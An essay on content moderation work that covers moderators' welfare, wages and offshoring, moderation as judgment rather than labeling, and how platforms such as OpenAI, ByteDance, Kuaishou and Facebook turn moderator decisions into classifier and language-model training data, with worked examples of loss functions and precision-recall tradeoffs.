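A moderator who is laid off stops seeing beheadings but also stops being paid. Moderators could have had the same relief at any time by resigning, so those who stayed presumably thought the wage was worth it and would count a layoff as a loss. A defender of automation can answer that people judge this badly. Applicants can't easily learn what the work is like when moderators must keep it secret, and they may not foresee how it will affect them. Kevin says that he and his colleagues suffer from "real depression" and that this is his last year in the job. He also fears that software will replace him, which is consistent with wanting to leave, because he would like to choose when he goes.

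Concern for moderators' welfare is a reason to have software view harmful content in their place, but it doesn't determine who should keep the savings. A company that automated for its moderators' sake could move them to safer work, or pay for their treatment and cover their lost wages for a period.

People who keep their jobs may not get much relief either. Each moderator at a company might review 500 items a day, 25 of them graphic. If software then handles 400 of those items, mostly easy ones and only 10 of the graphic ones, each moderator is left with 100 items, 15 of them graphic. If the company cuts four-fifths of its moderators and keeps the rest at 500 items a day, each will see 75 graphic items. Moderators as a group will see 40% less graphic material, but each remaining moderator will see three times as much as before.

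TikTok's figures suggest that it has done better than this. Law reported a 76% drop in the most graphic violent or sexual content reaching human moderators. If the number of moderators also fell by 41%, as TikTok's EU total did between early 2024 and early 2026, the average remaining moderator would see about 59% less of it. However, Law did not specify the period for the 76% drop, and some moderators could see far more than the average because TikTok has grouped its safety staff into specialized areas. At Meta, the reports to law enforcement that people will still handle are likely to include child abuse and threats to kill, so people will continue to see some of the hardest material.

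Automation can also create work for the remaining moderators. Michael Nkoko, who moderated for a Meta contractor, told Bloomberg that the software's senseless removals led to extra appeals, while his daily quota stayed the same. If software leaves up footage of a killing that a moderator would have caught, it exposes users who are unpaid and have had no warning.

Some of the work that disappears from one office has moved to another. When TikTok announced cuts in 2025, it said that AI reduced the distressing content its moderators saw, but it also planned to relocate the affected employees' work, according to an AFP report on SpaceDaily. Sky News understood that agency workers abroad would replace some of the more than 400 London moderators losing their jobs, Channel 103 reported. Britain's Trades Union Congress named Kenya and the Philippines as likely locations and called the wages there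 poverty pay. The argument that automation spares moderators from distressing content doesn't apply to this relocated work, because a person still has to watch the videos.

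## The view that moderation is judgment, not labeling

Critics who call moderation data labor ask who should profit from moderators' decisions, and platforms ask what those decisions cost, but both treat the single decision as the unit of work. Much of the research does too, according to *Automated Platform Governance Through Visibility and Scale* (Wright, 2022), which notes that researchers tend to judge moderation software by how accurate its decisions are. Other writers think this leaves out most of the job, because moderators also work out what people meant, settle quarrels, explain and rewrite rules, and try to keep a community worth visiting.

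Minna Ruckenstein and Linda Turunen found moderators in Finland who wanted to nurture conversations as well as remove unwanted comments, an outlook the researchers called the "logic of care". In *Unohda median murros*, the final report of their research project, Ruckenstein, Turunen and colleagues (2020) concluded that software frees moderators for other work when it works well, and makes people resemble algorithms when it works badly. The public broadcaster Yle, which cooperated with the project, stopped using AI to moderate its online discussions in early 2020 because it thought only a person could catch their tone. Today's language models detect tone far better than Yle's software did, so Yle's decision is better evidence of what moderators value than of what machines can do.

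King's College London's *Uncovering the highly skilled emotional work of content moderators* (2025) describes something similar at Care Opinion, a British non-profit site where patients review their healthcare. Moderators there have to protect themselves from distressing stories while staying engaged enough to protect vulnerable users. A moderator who had learned to feel nothing would presumably be worse at protecting those users.

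### Civic labor on Reddit

*The Civic Labor of Online Moderators* (Matias, 2016) gives the fullest account of moderation as more than making decisions. It covers the volunteers who moderate Reddit's communities, or subreddits, each of which has its own moderators. Matias spent four months among them in 2015, interviewed 14 and collected data on more than 52,000 subreddits. He uses "civic labor" to mean work in which a moderator has to satisfy the platform, the community and the other moderators at once. Reddit's staff can remove a moderator who seems inactive or abusive, and senior moderators can remove junior ones. Ordinary members can't remove moderators directly, but they can mock a moderator's announcements until the moderator resigns.

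Much of the work therefore consists of staying legitimate, through tasks other than making decisions about posts. Moderators share an inbox where people contest removals, sometimes with arguments about policy or threats of violence. Some teams publish reports on what they have removed. Moderators also choose their colleagues, which can take over a month. One popular subreddit received 600 applications and shortlisted 60 for interviews. In another, which had frequent conflicts, the main moderator advertised for an impartial outsider. Members objected that an outsider wouldn't know the subject and proposed a balanced "3 party system", which was still running more than a year later.

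Matias also reads Reddit's 2015 blackout differently from the researchers who count it as a data strike. More than 2,200 subreddits closed after the company dismissed an employee who had helped moderators run live question-and-answer sessions. The moderators wanted better software and a company that talked to them. They did not ask for pay, and in interviews they insisted that they weren't after money. One told Matias, "I run communities and reddit is the tool I use to do that." Some moderators held a vote of their members before closing, and some who hadn't consulted anyone lost their positions afterwards.

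That makes it harder to describe these volunteers as unpaid data workers, but doesn't rule it out. Terranova argued that a company can exploit work that people give willingly, and Matias agrees that Reddit's business depends on the volunteers. Another interviewee contrasted Reddit with AOL, which had managed its volunteers much more closely and eventually paid $15 million to settle their lawsuit. If volunteers tolerate the arrangement because it leaves them independent, they might ask for wages once a platform began telling them how to label posts for its models.

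### What the moderator logs show

Reddit logs everything moderators do with its built-in tools, and normally only a subreddit's own moderators can see the log. Li, Hecht and Chancellor (2022), in *All That's Happening behind the Scenes*, asked 400 randomly chosen subreddits for their logs and got 42. They added logs from 84 subreddits that publish them through a bot, many of them on niche topics such as cryptocurrency. Together, the logs recorded over three million actions by more than 900 moderator accounts. Teams that share their logs may not be typical, but researchers outside Reddit are unlikely to get a perfect sample.

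Bots performed 73% of the actions, mostly removing content and marking or pinning comments. People performed the rest, 6,969 a day. The study sorts 64 types of action into seven groups. Its daily counts for human actions add up as follows.

| Group of actions | Human actions per day | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Approving posts and comments, or dismissing reports about them | 2,510 | 36% |
| Removing comments | 1,477 | 21% |
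| Editing the tags on posts | 837 | 12% |
| Engaging with the community, for instance by pinning or locking a thread | 822 | 12% |
| Removing posts | 821 | 12% |
| Banning, muting or admitting users | 249 | 4% |
| Changing rules, settings and wiki pages | 102 | 1% |

(The counts omit some rare actions, which make up the remaining 2%.)

Removals make up about a third of the total. Their share of human actions in individual subreddits ranges from 2% to 94%, and it is under 61% in more than half of them. The overall share is probably lower than in a typical subreddit because the busiest subreddits, which supply most of the actions, have a higher share of approvals.

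So moderators do much besides deleting things, but the same numbers are much weaker evidence that they aren't labeling. An approval labels content as allowed, and a tag that marks a post as sexual content is also a label. Approvals, removals and tags together make up 81% of the human actions. Approvals may be unusually good training data, since many of them correct a bot. In one subreddit, the bot made 0.9 removals for every comment that people submitted, and the moderators then reviewed the removals and restored what was acceptable.

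The better evidence for the judgment view is the work that the logs omit. Li, Hecht and Chancellor point out that the logs contain neither the moderators' replies to messages nor their discussions with each other. The logs also don't record how long each action took, so a ban that a team argued over all evening counts the same as the deletion of a spam link. The share of moderators' time spent on unlogged work is unknown and could be anywhere from a little to most of it.

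### A slur quoted by its target

Take an invented case. A woman writes in an online support group that a man on the bus called her a slur that morning and nobody said a word. She spells the slur out. Rule 3 of the group bans slurs, another member reports her, and a volunteer moderator opens the post. The moderator might consider:

- whether she is using the word or quoting it;
- whether she belongs to the people it insults, which may be clear only from things she wrote months ago;
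- whether rule 3 is there to stop abuse or to spare members the sight of the word;
- whether the person who reported her was upset or has a grudge;
- how others are replying, and whether any moderator will be awake to watch the thread;
- what the team did the last time this happened;
- what it would be like for her to have the post removed, on top of the bus;
- whether a warning label, a lock on replies or a few asterisks would do instead.

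Suppose the first replies are kind, but then, at midnight, two strangers start calling her the same thing. The moderator takes the post down, bans the strangers, and writes to her to apologize and invite her to post again in the morning with the word starred out. The log records the time, the moderator's name, a reference to the post and "removed, rule 3".

Nearly everything on the list is missing from the record. An engineer who trains a classifier on it teaches the classifier that a post like hers is hate speech, which the moderator never believed. If she posts again with asterisks and the moderator approves it, the classifier also learns to use asterisks to tell abuse from a complaint about abuse. Another moderator might have left the original post up. Researchers can measure how often moderators disagree in this way, but not from a single stored decision. *Ethical scaling for content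 moderation* (Udupa, Maronikolakis and Wisiorek, 2023) describes similar ambiguities in annotating hateful text for AI systems, so the problem also affects labels made specifically for training.

The company could avoid some of the loss. It still has the replies and the woman's old posts, and it could give those to its engineers as well. It could also ask moderators for a reason. But it can't reconstruct afterwards which of these things decided the matter.

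### How far this fits paid moderators

The view that moderation is judgment fits FanBase, the chat platform with an in-house team, rather well. The head of policy told Roberts and colleagues that he wanted moderators to think like federal judges, who decide the case in front of them but can also strike down a bad law. A specialist there said that the safety team, not the company, made the rules. When the team argued about false claims of election fraud, one worry was that its members, mostly left-leaning, were going too easy on right-wing chat rooms to seem fair, a concern that a drop-down menu of labels has no option for.

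An outsourced moderator with a few seconds per video and no say over the rules has far less room for judgment. The platform has designed the job to be as close to labeling as possible, which fits the experience of the worker in Venezuela who learned to think like a machine. For these workers, the judgment view is partly a complaint about how companies have designed the job. The view may be becoming more accurate, though, because, as Stenzel and colleagues note, the cases that software leaves for people are often the most complex.

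### Scale as a reason to automate

Gillespie's *Content moderation, AI, and the question of scale* questions whether the size of Facebook or YouTube makes automation inevitable. The usual argument for automation is that such careful judgment is impractical when people upload 100 million videos a day. An essay in the technology magazine Logic adds that very large platforms differ in kind from small ones, and that they refer to their "community" in the singular though they have become far more complex than the word suggests. If so, growth makes context harder to interpret and also gives companies a reason to stop considering it.

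Blackwell's workshops also support this view. The professionals agreed that good moderation is, among other things, both consistent and contextual, but these two goals are in tension. A company that wants one rule for every country gets consistency but also, in Blackwell's view, vague policies with a Western slant.

The criticism is fair, but somebody or something still has to check the videos. One alternative is to divide a platform into communities that moderate themselves. Gibson (2023), in *What Teams Do*, estimates that sites such as Facebook depend on tens of millions of volunteer moderators, hundreds of times the usual estimates for paid ones. The Reddit logs are also somewhat encouraging, since moderators of large subreddits took no more actions per post than moderators of small ones. But bots did nearly three-quarters of the work in those logs, and the human moderators were unpaid.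 TikTok's main feed also has no communities that could take on the job.

### What would follow for training, value and pay

If the judgment view is right, models trained on moderators' records learn from only part of the work, and least from moderators who prevent trouble. *Proactive Moderation of Online Discussions* (Schluger, 2022) describes Wikipedia moderators who try to calm a discussion before it turns nasty, to avoid removing anything or driving away a useful contributor. When they succeed, there is no removal to record. *PerspectiveMod* (Vecchi, Falk and colleagues, 2025) says that labeled data on how moderators improve discussions is scarce. *It Is Not Only the Negative that Deserves Attention!* (Jundi, Vecchi and colleagues, 2025) attributes the imbalance partly to the urgency of dealing with hate speech.

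On this view, a valuation that counts labels will be too low. For the same reason, pricing volunteers' hours from the logs alone gives only a minimum.

Paying per label looks even worse. If two moderators each see a quarrel starting, one might write privately to both sides and settle it, while the other does nothing until it has escalated, then removes forty comments and collects forty payments. Even if nobody behaved this way, the payments could poorly reflect the work done. In one large news subreddit, a single moderator performed 72% of the logged actions. That person would receive most of the money even if the other moderators had spent their evenings answering messages.

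### The reply from the other two views

People who hold the data labor view can accept nearly all of this. Even if a moderator regards the work as friendship, public service or a hobby, the company can still store the decisions and train systems on them. If labels capture only part of the work, they see that as a reason to ask for more than the price of the labels.

Platforms can make much the same point but conclude that their records only need to be good enough to train useful software, not to capture everything moderators think. Random errors largely cancel out over millions of examples, but systematic errors don't. If moderators regularly take down quoted slurs to protect the person quoting them, a classifier trained on those decisions will regularly penalize people for reporting abuse.

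Companies can also record more of a moderator's judgment. Kevin, the TikTok moderator who had to note whether a hand came down at a particular speed, was already turning much of his judgment into data. Software can help with the gentler side of moderation too. Schluger's team built a prototype that scored how likely a Wikipedia discussion was to go wrong, and moderators found that the scores tended to match their intuitions. *Beyond Moderation*, a Stanford working paper, tests an AI system that drafts statements of common ground for people in a political discussion to vote on.

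The line between judgment and labeling therefore depends a good deal on what a company writes down. Civic labor is harder to turn into labeling, because Reddit's members want, in part, a moderator they can argue with and, if necessary, remove. A model can draft the apology to the woman on the bus, but she may still want to know who took her post down.

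## How moderators' decisions become training data

Often the only record of a moderator's decision is a rule number and an action. Before a model can learn from such records, somebody has to define the categories, choose which items people will review, settle disagreements and store the results in a usable form. Outsiders know only parts of this process. Blackwell observes that most research on platform governance relies mainly on assumptions about what professionals do. The fullest public account comes from OpenAI, which built a classifier for text passing through its own products. Engineers at Facebook, at TikTok and its parent company ByteDance, and at the Chinese short-video platform Kuaishou have described other parts.

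### Writing a rule as categories

A rule such as "no hate speech" is too loose to give consistent labels, so someone has to divide it into narrower categories first. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) sets out OpenAI's categories of undesired text: sexual content, hateful content, violence, self-harm and harassment. It divides the first three into grades. For hateful content, the worst grade covers threats and calls for violence, and the next covers derogatory stereotypes. Two further grades are acceptable: neutral mentions of a group, and hate speech quoted in order to comment on it. Under this scheme, the woman's repetition of the slur from the bus should be labeled "allowed", if the labeler notices that she is quoting.

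Markov and colleagues found that finer grades reduced disagreement among labelers. They also held regular meetings about borderline cases and then rewrote the instructions so that labelers would rely less on their own judgment. They did this because vague instructions lead people to label similar texts differently, which gives the model conflicting examples.

Even detailed categories can miss context. OpenAI's scheme counts "I will kill you" as violence, though the line may be harmless in a novel. Facebook has the same difficulty with pictures. Halevy, Canton-Ferrer and colleagues (2020) point out in *Preserving Integrity in Online Social Networks* that a photo of a bloody body probably breaks the rules but may be acceptable if it shows a birth.

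Kuaishou adds new categories of violation based on the cases its moderators find. *VLM as Policy* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares this to common law, in which judges reason from earlier cases instead of a fixed code. The list began with 15 categories. When moderators found a video that broke the rules but fitted none of the 15, a language model proposed a new category, and people reviewed the proposals before adding any to the list, which now has more than 100. The moderators who found those videos were helping to expand the list as well as supplying examples for it.

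### Choosing what people label

The simplest method is to label a random sample of posts, but labelers then spend most of their effort on harmless ones. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) asked trained native speakers to label 540,000 tweets from one day in September 2022, with three people judging each tweet. They estimated that 0.29% of tweets were hateful, or about three in every 1,000.

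User reports are a cheaper way to find violations. Kuaishou picked 50,000 training videos partly from those with the most reports, those that more than half of the people reacting to them disliked, and those with overwhelmingly negative comments. Its examples of acceptable videos came from a queue of high-quality videos that nobody had reported. Propaganda that circulates only among people who like it will attract few reports, so this method may never bring it to a labeler. The dull but harmless videos that make up much of any platform also fall into neither group, so the model is trained on few of the videos it could easily remove by mistake.

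OpenAI used active learning, in which the current model helps choose what people label next. The model scored a large random batch of text from OpenAI's products. Engineers then picked some items at random, some that scored above a threshold for one of the categories, and some that scored close to 0.5, where the model was least certain.

Markov and colleagues compared this method with random sampling. Both versions started with 6,000 labeled public examples and added about 2,000 items from a pool of 500,000 in each of three rounds. About 40% of the items that active learning selected contained undesired content, compared with 3.4% of the random ones. The relative difference was largest for hateful threats, at 0.67% compared with 0.03%. In a batch of 2,000, that is about 13 examples rather than one at most. The model trained on the actively chosen items also improved more in every category.

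Active learning reduces the number of labels needed, but it makes the work more unpleasant. By these figures, it made undesired text about twelve times as common in what the labelers had to read.

For some categories there was too little text to start, so OpenAI had GPT-3, an early language model, write passages about subjects such as self-harm. OpenAI used these passages to train both the first classifier and the labelers.

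### Second opinions and stored records

Moderators often disagree, even within one community. *Venire* (Koshy, Choi, et al., 2024) cites two audits in which moderators reviewed old comments from large Reddit communities. Two moderators reviewing the same comment disagreed 13% of the time in one audit and 23% in the other. Moderators disagreed with the comment's original outcome in just over a quarter of cases. A model trained on those outcomes would learn from many decisions that another moderator would have made differently.

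Companies deal with this partly by asking more than one person. Halevy and colleagues describe a process in which a post comes down if several reviewers agree that it breaks a rule. *Facebook 'labels' posts by hand, posing privacy questions*, a Reuters investigation by Vengattil and Dave (2019), describes a Facebook project in which two people labeled each item and a third joined in if they disagreed. This gives the same result as a majority vote of three, because the third person can't change the outcome when the first two agree.

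Suppose each labeler is right 85% of the time, an invented figure. If their mistakes are independent, a majority of three will be right about 94% of the time:

0.85³ + 3 × 0.85² × 0.15 ≈ 0.94

The third labeler is needed for only about a quarter of the items, so the company pays for roughly 2.3 labels per item instead of three. But voting won't help if all three labelers misread the rule in the same way.

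Facebook also developed a more elaborate system called CLARA. According to *QUEST* (2021), a study of review queues, CLARA uses the decisions of many reviewers to estimate how often the reviewers themselves make each kind of mistake. It then uses these estimates to combine the decisions into a more accurate answer.

Voting also discards information. If two labelers mark a slur as hateful and a third disagrees, knowing that members of the insulted group use it affectionately, only the label "hateful" is stored. Markov and colleagues acknowledge that majority votes can silence minority views in this way. For its public test set of 1,000 videos, Kuaishou kept only videos on which the labelers had agreed. A model's score on that set may be too high, because the videos that people found hardest to agree on are missing.

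A label is usually useless for training without the item it describes, so companies must also store the item. Facebook told Reuters that it matches its labeled posts against users' deletion requests and changes in privacy settings. According to *UNIVID* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), ByteDance permanently purges deleted and private videos after a set period and keeps acceptable videos only for a limited time. A user can therefore take a moderator's label out of use by deleting the video. OpenAI lets customers keep their text out of training. Its labelers can leave the project, but Markov and colleagues mention no option for labelers to keep their labels out of training.

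### What one label does in training

During training, the software compares the model's score for an item with the stored label and calculates a penalty, known as the cross-entropy loss. For one item and one rule, it is:

L = −[y × ln(p) + (1 − y) × ln(1 − p)]

Here *y* is the label, which is 1 if the moderator decided the item breaks the rule and 0 if not. The model's score, *p*, lies between 0 and 1, and ln is the natural logarithm. Only half of the formula matters for any one item, because the other half is multiplied by zero.

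If a moderator has labeled the fight clip as graphic violence and the model scores it at 0.9, the loss is 0.11. At 0.5 it is 0.69, and at 0.1 it is 2.30. The loss is small when the score is close to the moderator's label and grows steeply as the score nears the opposite label. The software then adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly to reduce the loss and moves on to other items.

This correction grows with the gap between the model's score and the label. For the fight clip, it is nine times as strong at a score of 0.1 as at 0.9. Labeling an item that the model already scores correctly therefore changes the model very little, which is one reason to look for items with uncertain scores.

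The formula treats the moderator's label as correct. A mistaken label can change the model more than a correct one, since a good model's prediction will tend to differ from it. OpenAI used such differences to find mistakes. Engineers split the training data in half, trained a separate model on each half and used each model to score the other half. They then checked a random portion of the items where the model's prediction differed from the label. If more than 30% of the checked labels were wrong, people relabeled all the items where the two differed.

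The same formula determines what a score means when moderators disagree. If they have removed seven of ten nearly identical posts, a score of 0.7 gives the lowest total loss on those posts. The score then estimates how often moderators would remove such a post, not how harmful it is. If the company had instead labeled each post by majority vote, all ten labels would probably be "remove", and training would push the score toward 1 even though moderators disagree about these posts.

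Another problem is that a label applies to a whole passage, so the model has to infer which words led to it. OpenAI's classifier at one point classified the phrase "all immigrants" on its own as hateful. Markov and colleagues suspect this happened because 17 of the 21 training examples containing the phrase were undesired. They added examples written to correct such mistakes, but labels for real text from OpenAI's own products seem to have helped more. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, a model trained on about 90,000 public examples scored 0.417 for hateful content. Adding 69,000 artificial examples raised this to 0.551, and adding 60,000 labeled items from OpenAI's products raised it to 0.843. For self-harm, the same steps raised the score from 0.063 to 0.086 and then to 0.621.

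### From scores to removals

The company sets thresholds that determine how a classifier's score affects a post. Halevy and colleagues describe a process in which software removes a post immediately if the classifier's confidence is very high, sends less certain cases to reviewers and leaves the rest alone. *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (2022) describes a similar system for Facebook's rule on violence and incitement, in which software hides content that scores above a first threshold and applies stronger measures at higher scores.

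In a hypothetical example, users upload 1,000,000 posts, of which 10,000 break a rule. Software with a recall of 60% finds 6,000 of these violations. If its precision is 90%, those 6,000 make up 90% of everything it removes, so it removes 6,000 ÷ 0.9, or about 6,667 posts. About 667 of the removed posts broke no rule, and 4,000 violations stay up.

Now suppose the company pays for better labels. It rewrites a confusing instruction, has people correct the old labels and retrains the model. It can use the improvement in different ways, depending on where it sets the threshold:

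| | Posts removed | Correct removals | False removals | Missed violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels (precision 90%, recall 60%) | 6,667 | 6,000 | 667 | 4,000 |
| Better labels, same precision (90%, 70%) | 7,778 | 7,000 | 778 | 3,000 |
| Better labels, same recall (95%, 60%) | 6,316 | 6,000 | 316 | 4,000 |

In the second row, the company catches 1,000 more violations but also wrongly removes more posts than before, because it removes more posts in total and 10% of removals are still wrong. In the third row, it catches no more violations than before but wrongly removes fewer than half as many posts. Good labels make both improvements possible, and someone at the company chooses between them.

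Better reference labels can also change the figures, even when the software is unchanged and removes the same posts. Suppose senior reviewers recheck the 667 false removals and conclude that 200 of the posts did break the rule. Precision would then rise from 90% to 93%.

The company can also use people to catch some of the violations the original software missed. Suppose it sends the next 10,000 highest-scoring posts to reviewers, and 2,500 are violations. If the reviewers judge every post correctly, missed violations fall from 4,000 to 1,500.

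Tonneau and colleagues tested widely used classifiers on their representative sample of tweets, along with the language model GPT-5.1, which newer models have since overtaken. No threshold gave both high precision and high recall. The software often mistook merely offensive tweets for hateful ones, and it also made errors on tweets that quoted hate. But the classifiers were much better at ranking tweets. On average, about half of the hateful tweets were among the 3.2% with the highest scores. In a million tweets, reviewers would have to read 32,000 to find roughly 1,450 hateful ones, or one in every 22, compared with one in every 345 if they read tweets at random.

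### Appeals, errors and blind spots

Once the system is running, its mistakes can become new training data. If a moderator rejects the model's suggestion, or a user wins an appeal, the company has a label for an item the model got wrong. Companies rarely disclose whether a successful appeal also corrects the stored label. If it doesn't, the user gets the post back but the model may keep learning from the original mistake.

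Appeals also reveal only wrongful removals. In the invented example, if a third of the 667 people with wrongly removed posts appealed and won, the company would gain about 222 corrected labels. The company would learn nothing from these appeals about the 1,500 violations still online, because nobody appeals a decision to leave their own post up. User reports may reveal some of those violations, but not the ones their audience enjoys.

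This creates a sampling bias. If people review only what software or users have flagged, all the new labels describe flagged posts. In the example, the company knows of 8,500 violations: 6,000 that the software removed and 2,500 that reviewers found. It could conclude that the software catches 6,000 out of 8,500, or 71%, when the true figure is 60%. Worse, engineers might treat every post that nobody removed as acceptable, which would train the next model to approve the 1,500 violations that both the software and the reviewers missed.

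The remedy is to have people label some random posts as well, as OpenAI did. This is expensive because a random 10,000 of the 983,333 posts that neither the software removed nor people reviewed would contain only about 15 violations, compared with 2,500 per 10,000 in the review queue. The random sample is the only group of labels here that can show what the rest of the system overlooks, though a manager with a backlog will be tempted to skip it. Active learning can also distort scores, because a model trained on text that is 40% undesired may score ordinary posts too high. Engineers therefore need a realistic sample to set the thresholds.

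The problem also arises in TikTok's own research. *Filter-And-Refine* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a lightweight filter discards 97.5% of videos and a language model judges the rest. Wang and colleagues tested the model on 50,000 videos that people had carefully labeled, but all of them were videos the filter had sent to the model. The test therefore measures how well the model judges suspicious videos, but not how many violations the filter discarded. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the filter may miss some.

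### Three uses in a language model

A language model can use the same records in three ways, and ByteDance uses all three. Yang and colleagues describe UNIVID, a system that writes a description of each video and checks it against the company's rules. They say it runs on ByteDance's global short-video platform, presumably TikTok, though most of their reported results come from simulations.

The first use is fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on examples of a particular task. ByteDance fine-tuned a small version of UNIVID on 1 million videos that people had labeled, with five acceptable videos for every violation. The model learns to answer "Approve" or "Violation" and to name the rule. Training again uses cross-entropy loss, but the penalty now depends on the probability the model assigned to each word of the correct answer. In TikTok's earlier system, Wang and colleagues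 limited the answer to "Yes" or "No" and turned the relative likelihood of the two words into a score, so that engineers could set thresholds as they would for a classifier. Meta has also trained newer models on its reviewers' past decisions.

The second use is to put past decisions into the model's instructions. ByteDance keeps a collection of about 100,000 violations from cases that moderators labeled. Another language model rewrites each one as a short description with the name of the rule. When a new video arrives, software finds the three most similar cases and shows them to UNIVID along with the video. This requires no retraining, so a decision a moderator makes in the morning could influence other decisions by the afternoon.

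In ByteDance's simulation, adding these cases raised the share of otherwise missed violations that the system caught from 51.1% to 53.6%. But precision fell from 85.4% to 78.3%, a large loss for a small gain. One possible reason is that the collection contains only violations, so every example given to the model favors removal.

This method would also make a label's influence easier to trace than it is after training. A company could record which three cases the software retrieved for each video and count how often it retrieved a particular moderator's decisions. The count would not show whether those decisions changed the outcome, but it would give the company a far better basis than guesswork if it wanted to pay moderators for their decisions.

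The third use is testing, in which a model's answers are compared with the human ones. ByteDance built a test set of 17,210 videos, about two-thirds of them violations, with descriptions that people had checked and corrected. These records have to stay out of the training data, because a model trained on the answers can score well without having learned the rule.

In all three uses, the human part of a record is becoming harder to identify. For much of UNIVID's training data, the language model GPT-4o wrote the first description of a video, and trained annotators then corrected its mistakes and added the relevant rule. Annotators may well accept a draft that seems plausible. At Kuaishou, moderators first choose a category, and a language model then writes an explanation of why the video belongs there. A smaller model learns to reason from these explanations, but they are only guesses at what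 the moderators were thinking. Given the post about the bus and the label "hate speech", a language model could write a fluent case against the woman, even though the moderator removed her post to protect her.

UNIVID also supplies keywords that ByteDance's advertising system uses to match ads with suitable videos. So labels that people made for safety can also help a company sell advertising.

### What companies have confirmed

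YouTube made the link between review and training explicit in 2017. In *Expanding our work against abuse of our platform*, Susan Wojcicki, then its chief executive, announced that staff had reviewed nearly 2 million videos for violent extremism since June, "helping train our machine-learning technology" to find similar ones. YouTube had removed over 150,000 such videos in the same period. If all of those were among the 2 million, more than nine-tenths of the reviews ended with the video staying up. Those decisions could also help train the software, for example by providing examples of war reporting that it should leave up.

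Wojcicki did not explain whether YouTube used every decision, or how. She reported that software had flagged 98% of the videos that YouTube was removing for extremism. This could mean that the software found nearly all the extremist videos on YouTube, or that people seldom looked for videos it hadn't flagged.

The Reuters investigation of Facebook mostly describes workers categorizing posts rather than moderating them, though it is sometimes taken as evidence about moderation. Starting in 2018, as many as 260 contract workers at the outsourcing firm Wipro in Hyderabad, India, labeled a random sample of Facebook and Instagram posts, including private ones. They recorded details such as a post's subject, its occasion and what its author was trying to do, noting for example whether it was a selfie, a joke or an invitation. They did not have to decide whether it broke a rule. Workers told Vengattil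 and Dave that they saw about 700 items a day on average, while Facebook said the target was lower.

Facebook said the purpose was to understand how people's posts were changing, which could help it develop new features. It had not told the workers this. The company also confirmed that it had about 200 labeling projects at any one time, employing thousands of people, and that many of the projects trained software such as the system that ranks users' news feeds. In one project closer to moderation, at least 500 people at Cognizant, another outsourcing firm, looked for profanity and sensitive topics in videos to train a tool that helps advertisers avoid them. The investigation is good evidence that Facebook bought labels on a large scale, but it doesn't show that the company reused decisions from its review queues. Meta's later account of its classifiers is better evidence of that.

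The best-known case of labeling for a chatbot is the work Sama's employees in Kenya did for OpenAI. *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023) draws on hundreds of pages of internal documents and interviews with four of the workers. From November 2021, OpenAI sent Sama tens of thousands of passages of text, many of them describing abuse, murder, torture or self-harm in detail. About three dozen people worked in three teams, one each for sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. They labeled passages of roughly 100 to more than 1,000 words, and more senior workers called quality analysts checked the results. Three employees said they were expected to get through 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, while Sama gave the figure as 70.

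Workers had to interpret passages as well as spot offensive words. One worker read a story in which a character is raped but later appears to respond willingly, and asked OpenAI's researchers whether to label it as sexual violence. The document Perrigo saw contains no answer.

In February 2022, Sama also began a pilot to collect violent and sexual images for OpenAI. It delivered 1,400 images, and a billing document listed some of them under OpenAI's code for child sexual abuse. OpenAI said it had never wanted such images and had not opened them. Within weeks, Sama canceled the image project and all its other work for OpenAI, and it delivered the last labeled text in March.

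OpenAI confirmed to Perrigo that the Kenyan workers had contributed to a tool for detecting toxic content, which it later built into ChatGPT, and to efforts to remove such content from training data. Their labels may also have trained the classifier that Markov and colleagues describe. This connection is an inference from the matching subjects and timing, because Markov and colleagues thank their "data workers" without naming the firms that employed them.

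## How much human labels still add

Labels lose value as they accumulate. The 60,000 labeled items from OpenAI's own products raised its classifier's score for hateful content by 0.292, or about 0.005 per thousand labels. Another 60,000 could have added at most 0.157, because the score had already reached 0.843 and can't go above 1. Language models further reduce the value of new training labels, since they can often apply a written rule before anyone has labeled a post under it.

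Human decisions have uses besides training. They determine what happens to a post, and the company can check its software against them. A label that would barely improve a model can still be worth having for either reason.

### Moderation by written policy

Suppose the online support group decides to allow slurs that members quote from people who abused them. If the group relied on a classifier, people would have to relabel old posts under the new rule, and engineers would have to retrain it. With a language model, someone can add a sentence to the policy, and the model will apply the new version to the next post.

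Large general models are expensive to run on every post, so some engineers build smaller ones for moderation. *CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that takes any written policy and a post, and outputs 0 or 1. Willner, formerly of Facebook and OpenAI, now works with Chakrabarti at Zentropi, which released the model.

CoPE's developers trained it on contradictory examples so that it would follow the policy it was given rather than a general sense of hate speech. For each subject, they wrote one moderate policy and four stricter or looser ones, and for some subjects they added several slight variations on each. The same post appeared many times in the training data, labeled a violation under some policies but not others, so a model that ignored the policy would keep making mistakes.

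They scored it with F1, a measure that is high only when precision and recall are both high:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

On hate speech, CoPE had a precision of 89%, a recall of 93%, and an F1 of 91%. GPT-4o, a general model estimated to be about a hundred times larger, had an F1 of 87%. On a public set of hate speech examples labeled by other people, the two models tied at 84%. CoPE did worst on harassment, at 73%.

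The method needs rules that people can apply consistently. Chakrabarti and colleagues required near-identical answers from independent readers. They tested only US English and left out anything that depended on an author's intentions or on whether a claim was true, so their test omitted much of what moderators argue about.

### Synthetic examples and copied answers

A company that is short of examples can have a language model write some. These synthetic examples are cheap, but they mostly repeat the kinds of violation found in the model's training data, so they do little to help a classifier recognize new slang. OpenAI's classifier improved much less with synthetic examples than with real ones. Tonneau and colleagues used synthetic examples to check annotators' work. They hid two hateful tweets written by GPT-5.1 and two real ones in each batch of 2,500 tweets, and an annotator who missed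 any of the four had to redo the whole batch.

Companies can also have a strong model label posts, then train a smaller one to give the same answers. Chakrabarti and colleagues produced most of their training labels this way. They wrote a policy, had another language model reword it, and used a moderation tool built on GPT-4 to label posts under each version. People reviewed only the posts whose labels differed. They corrected those labels, clarified the policy and repeated the process until the two sets of labels nearly always matched.

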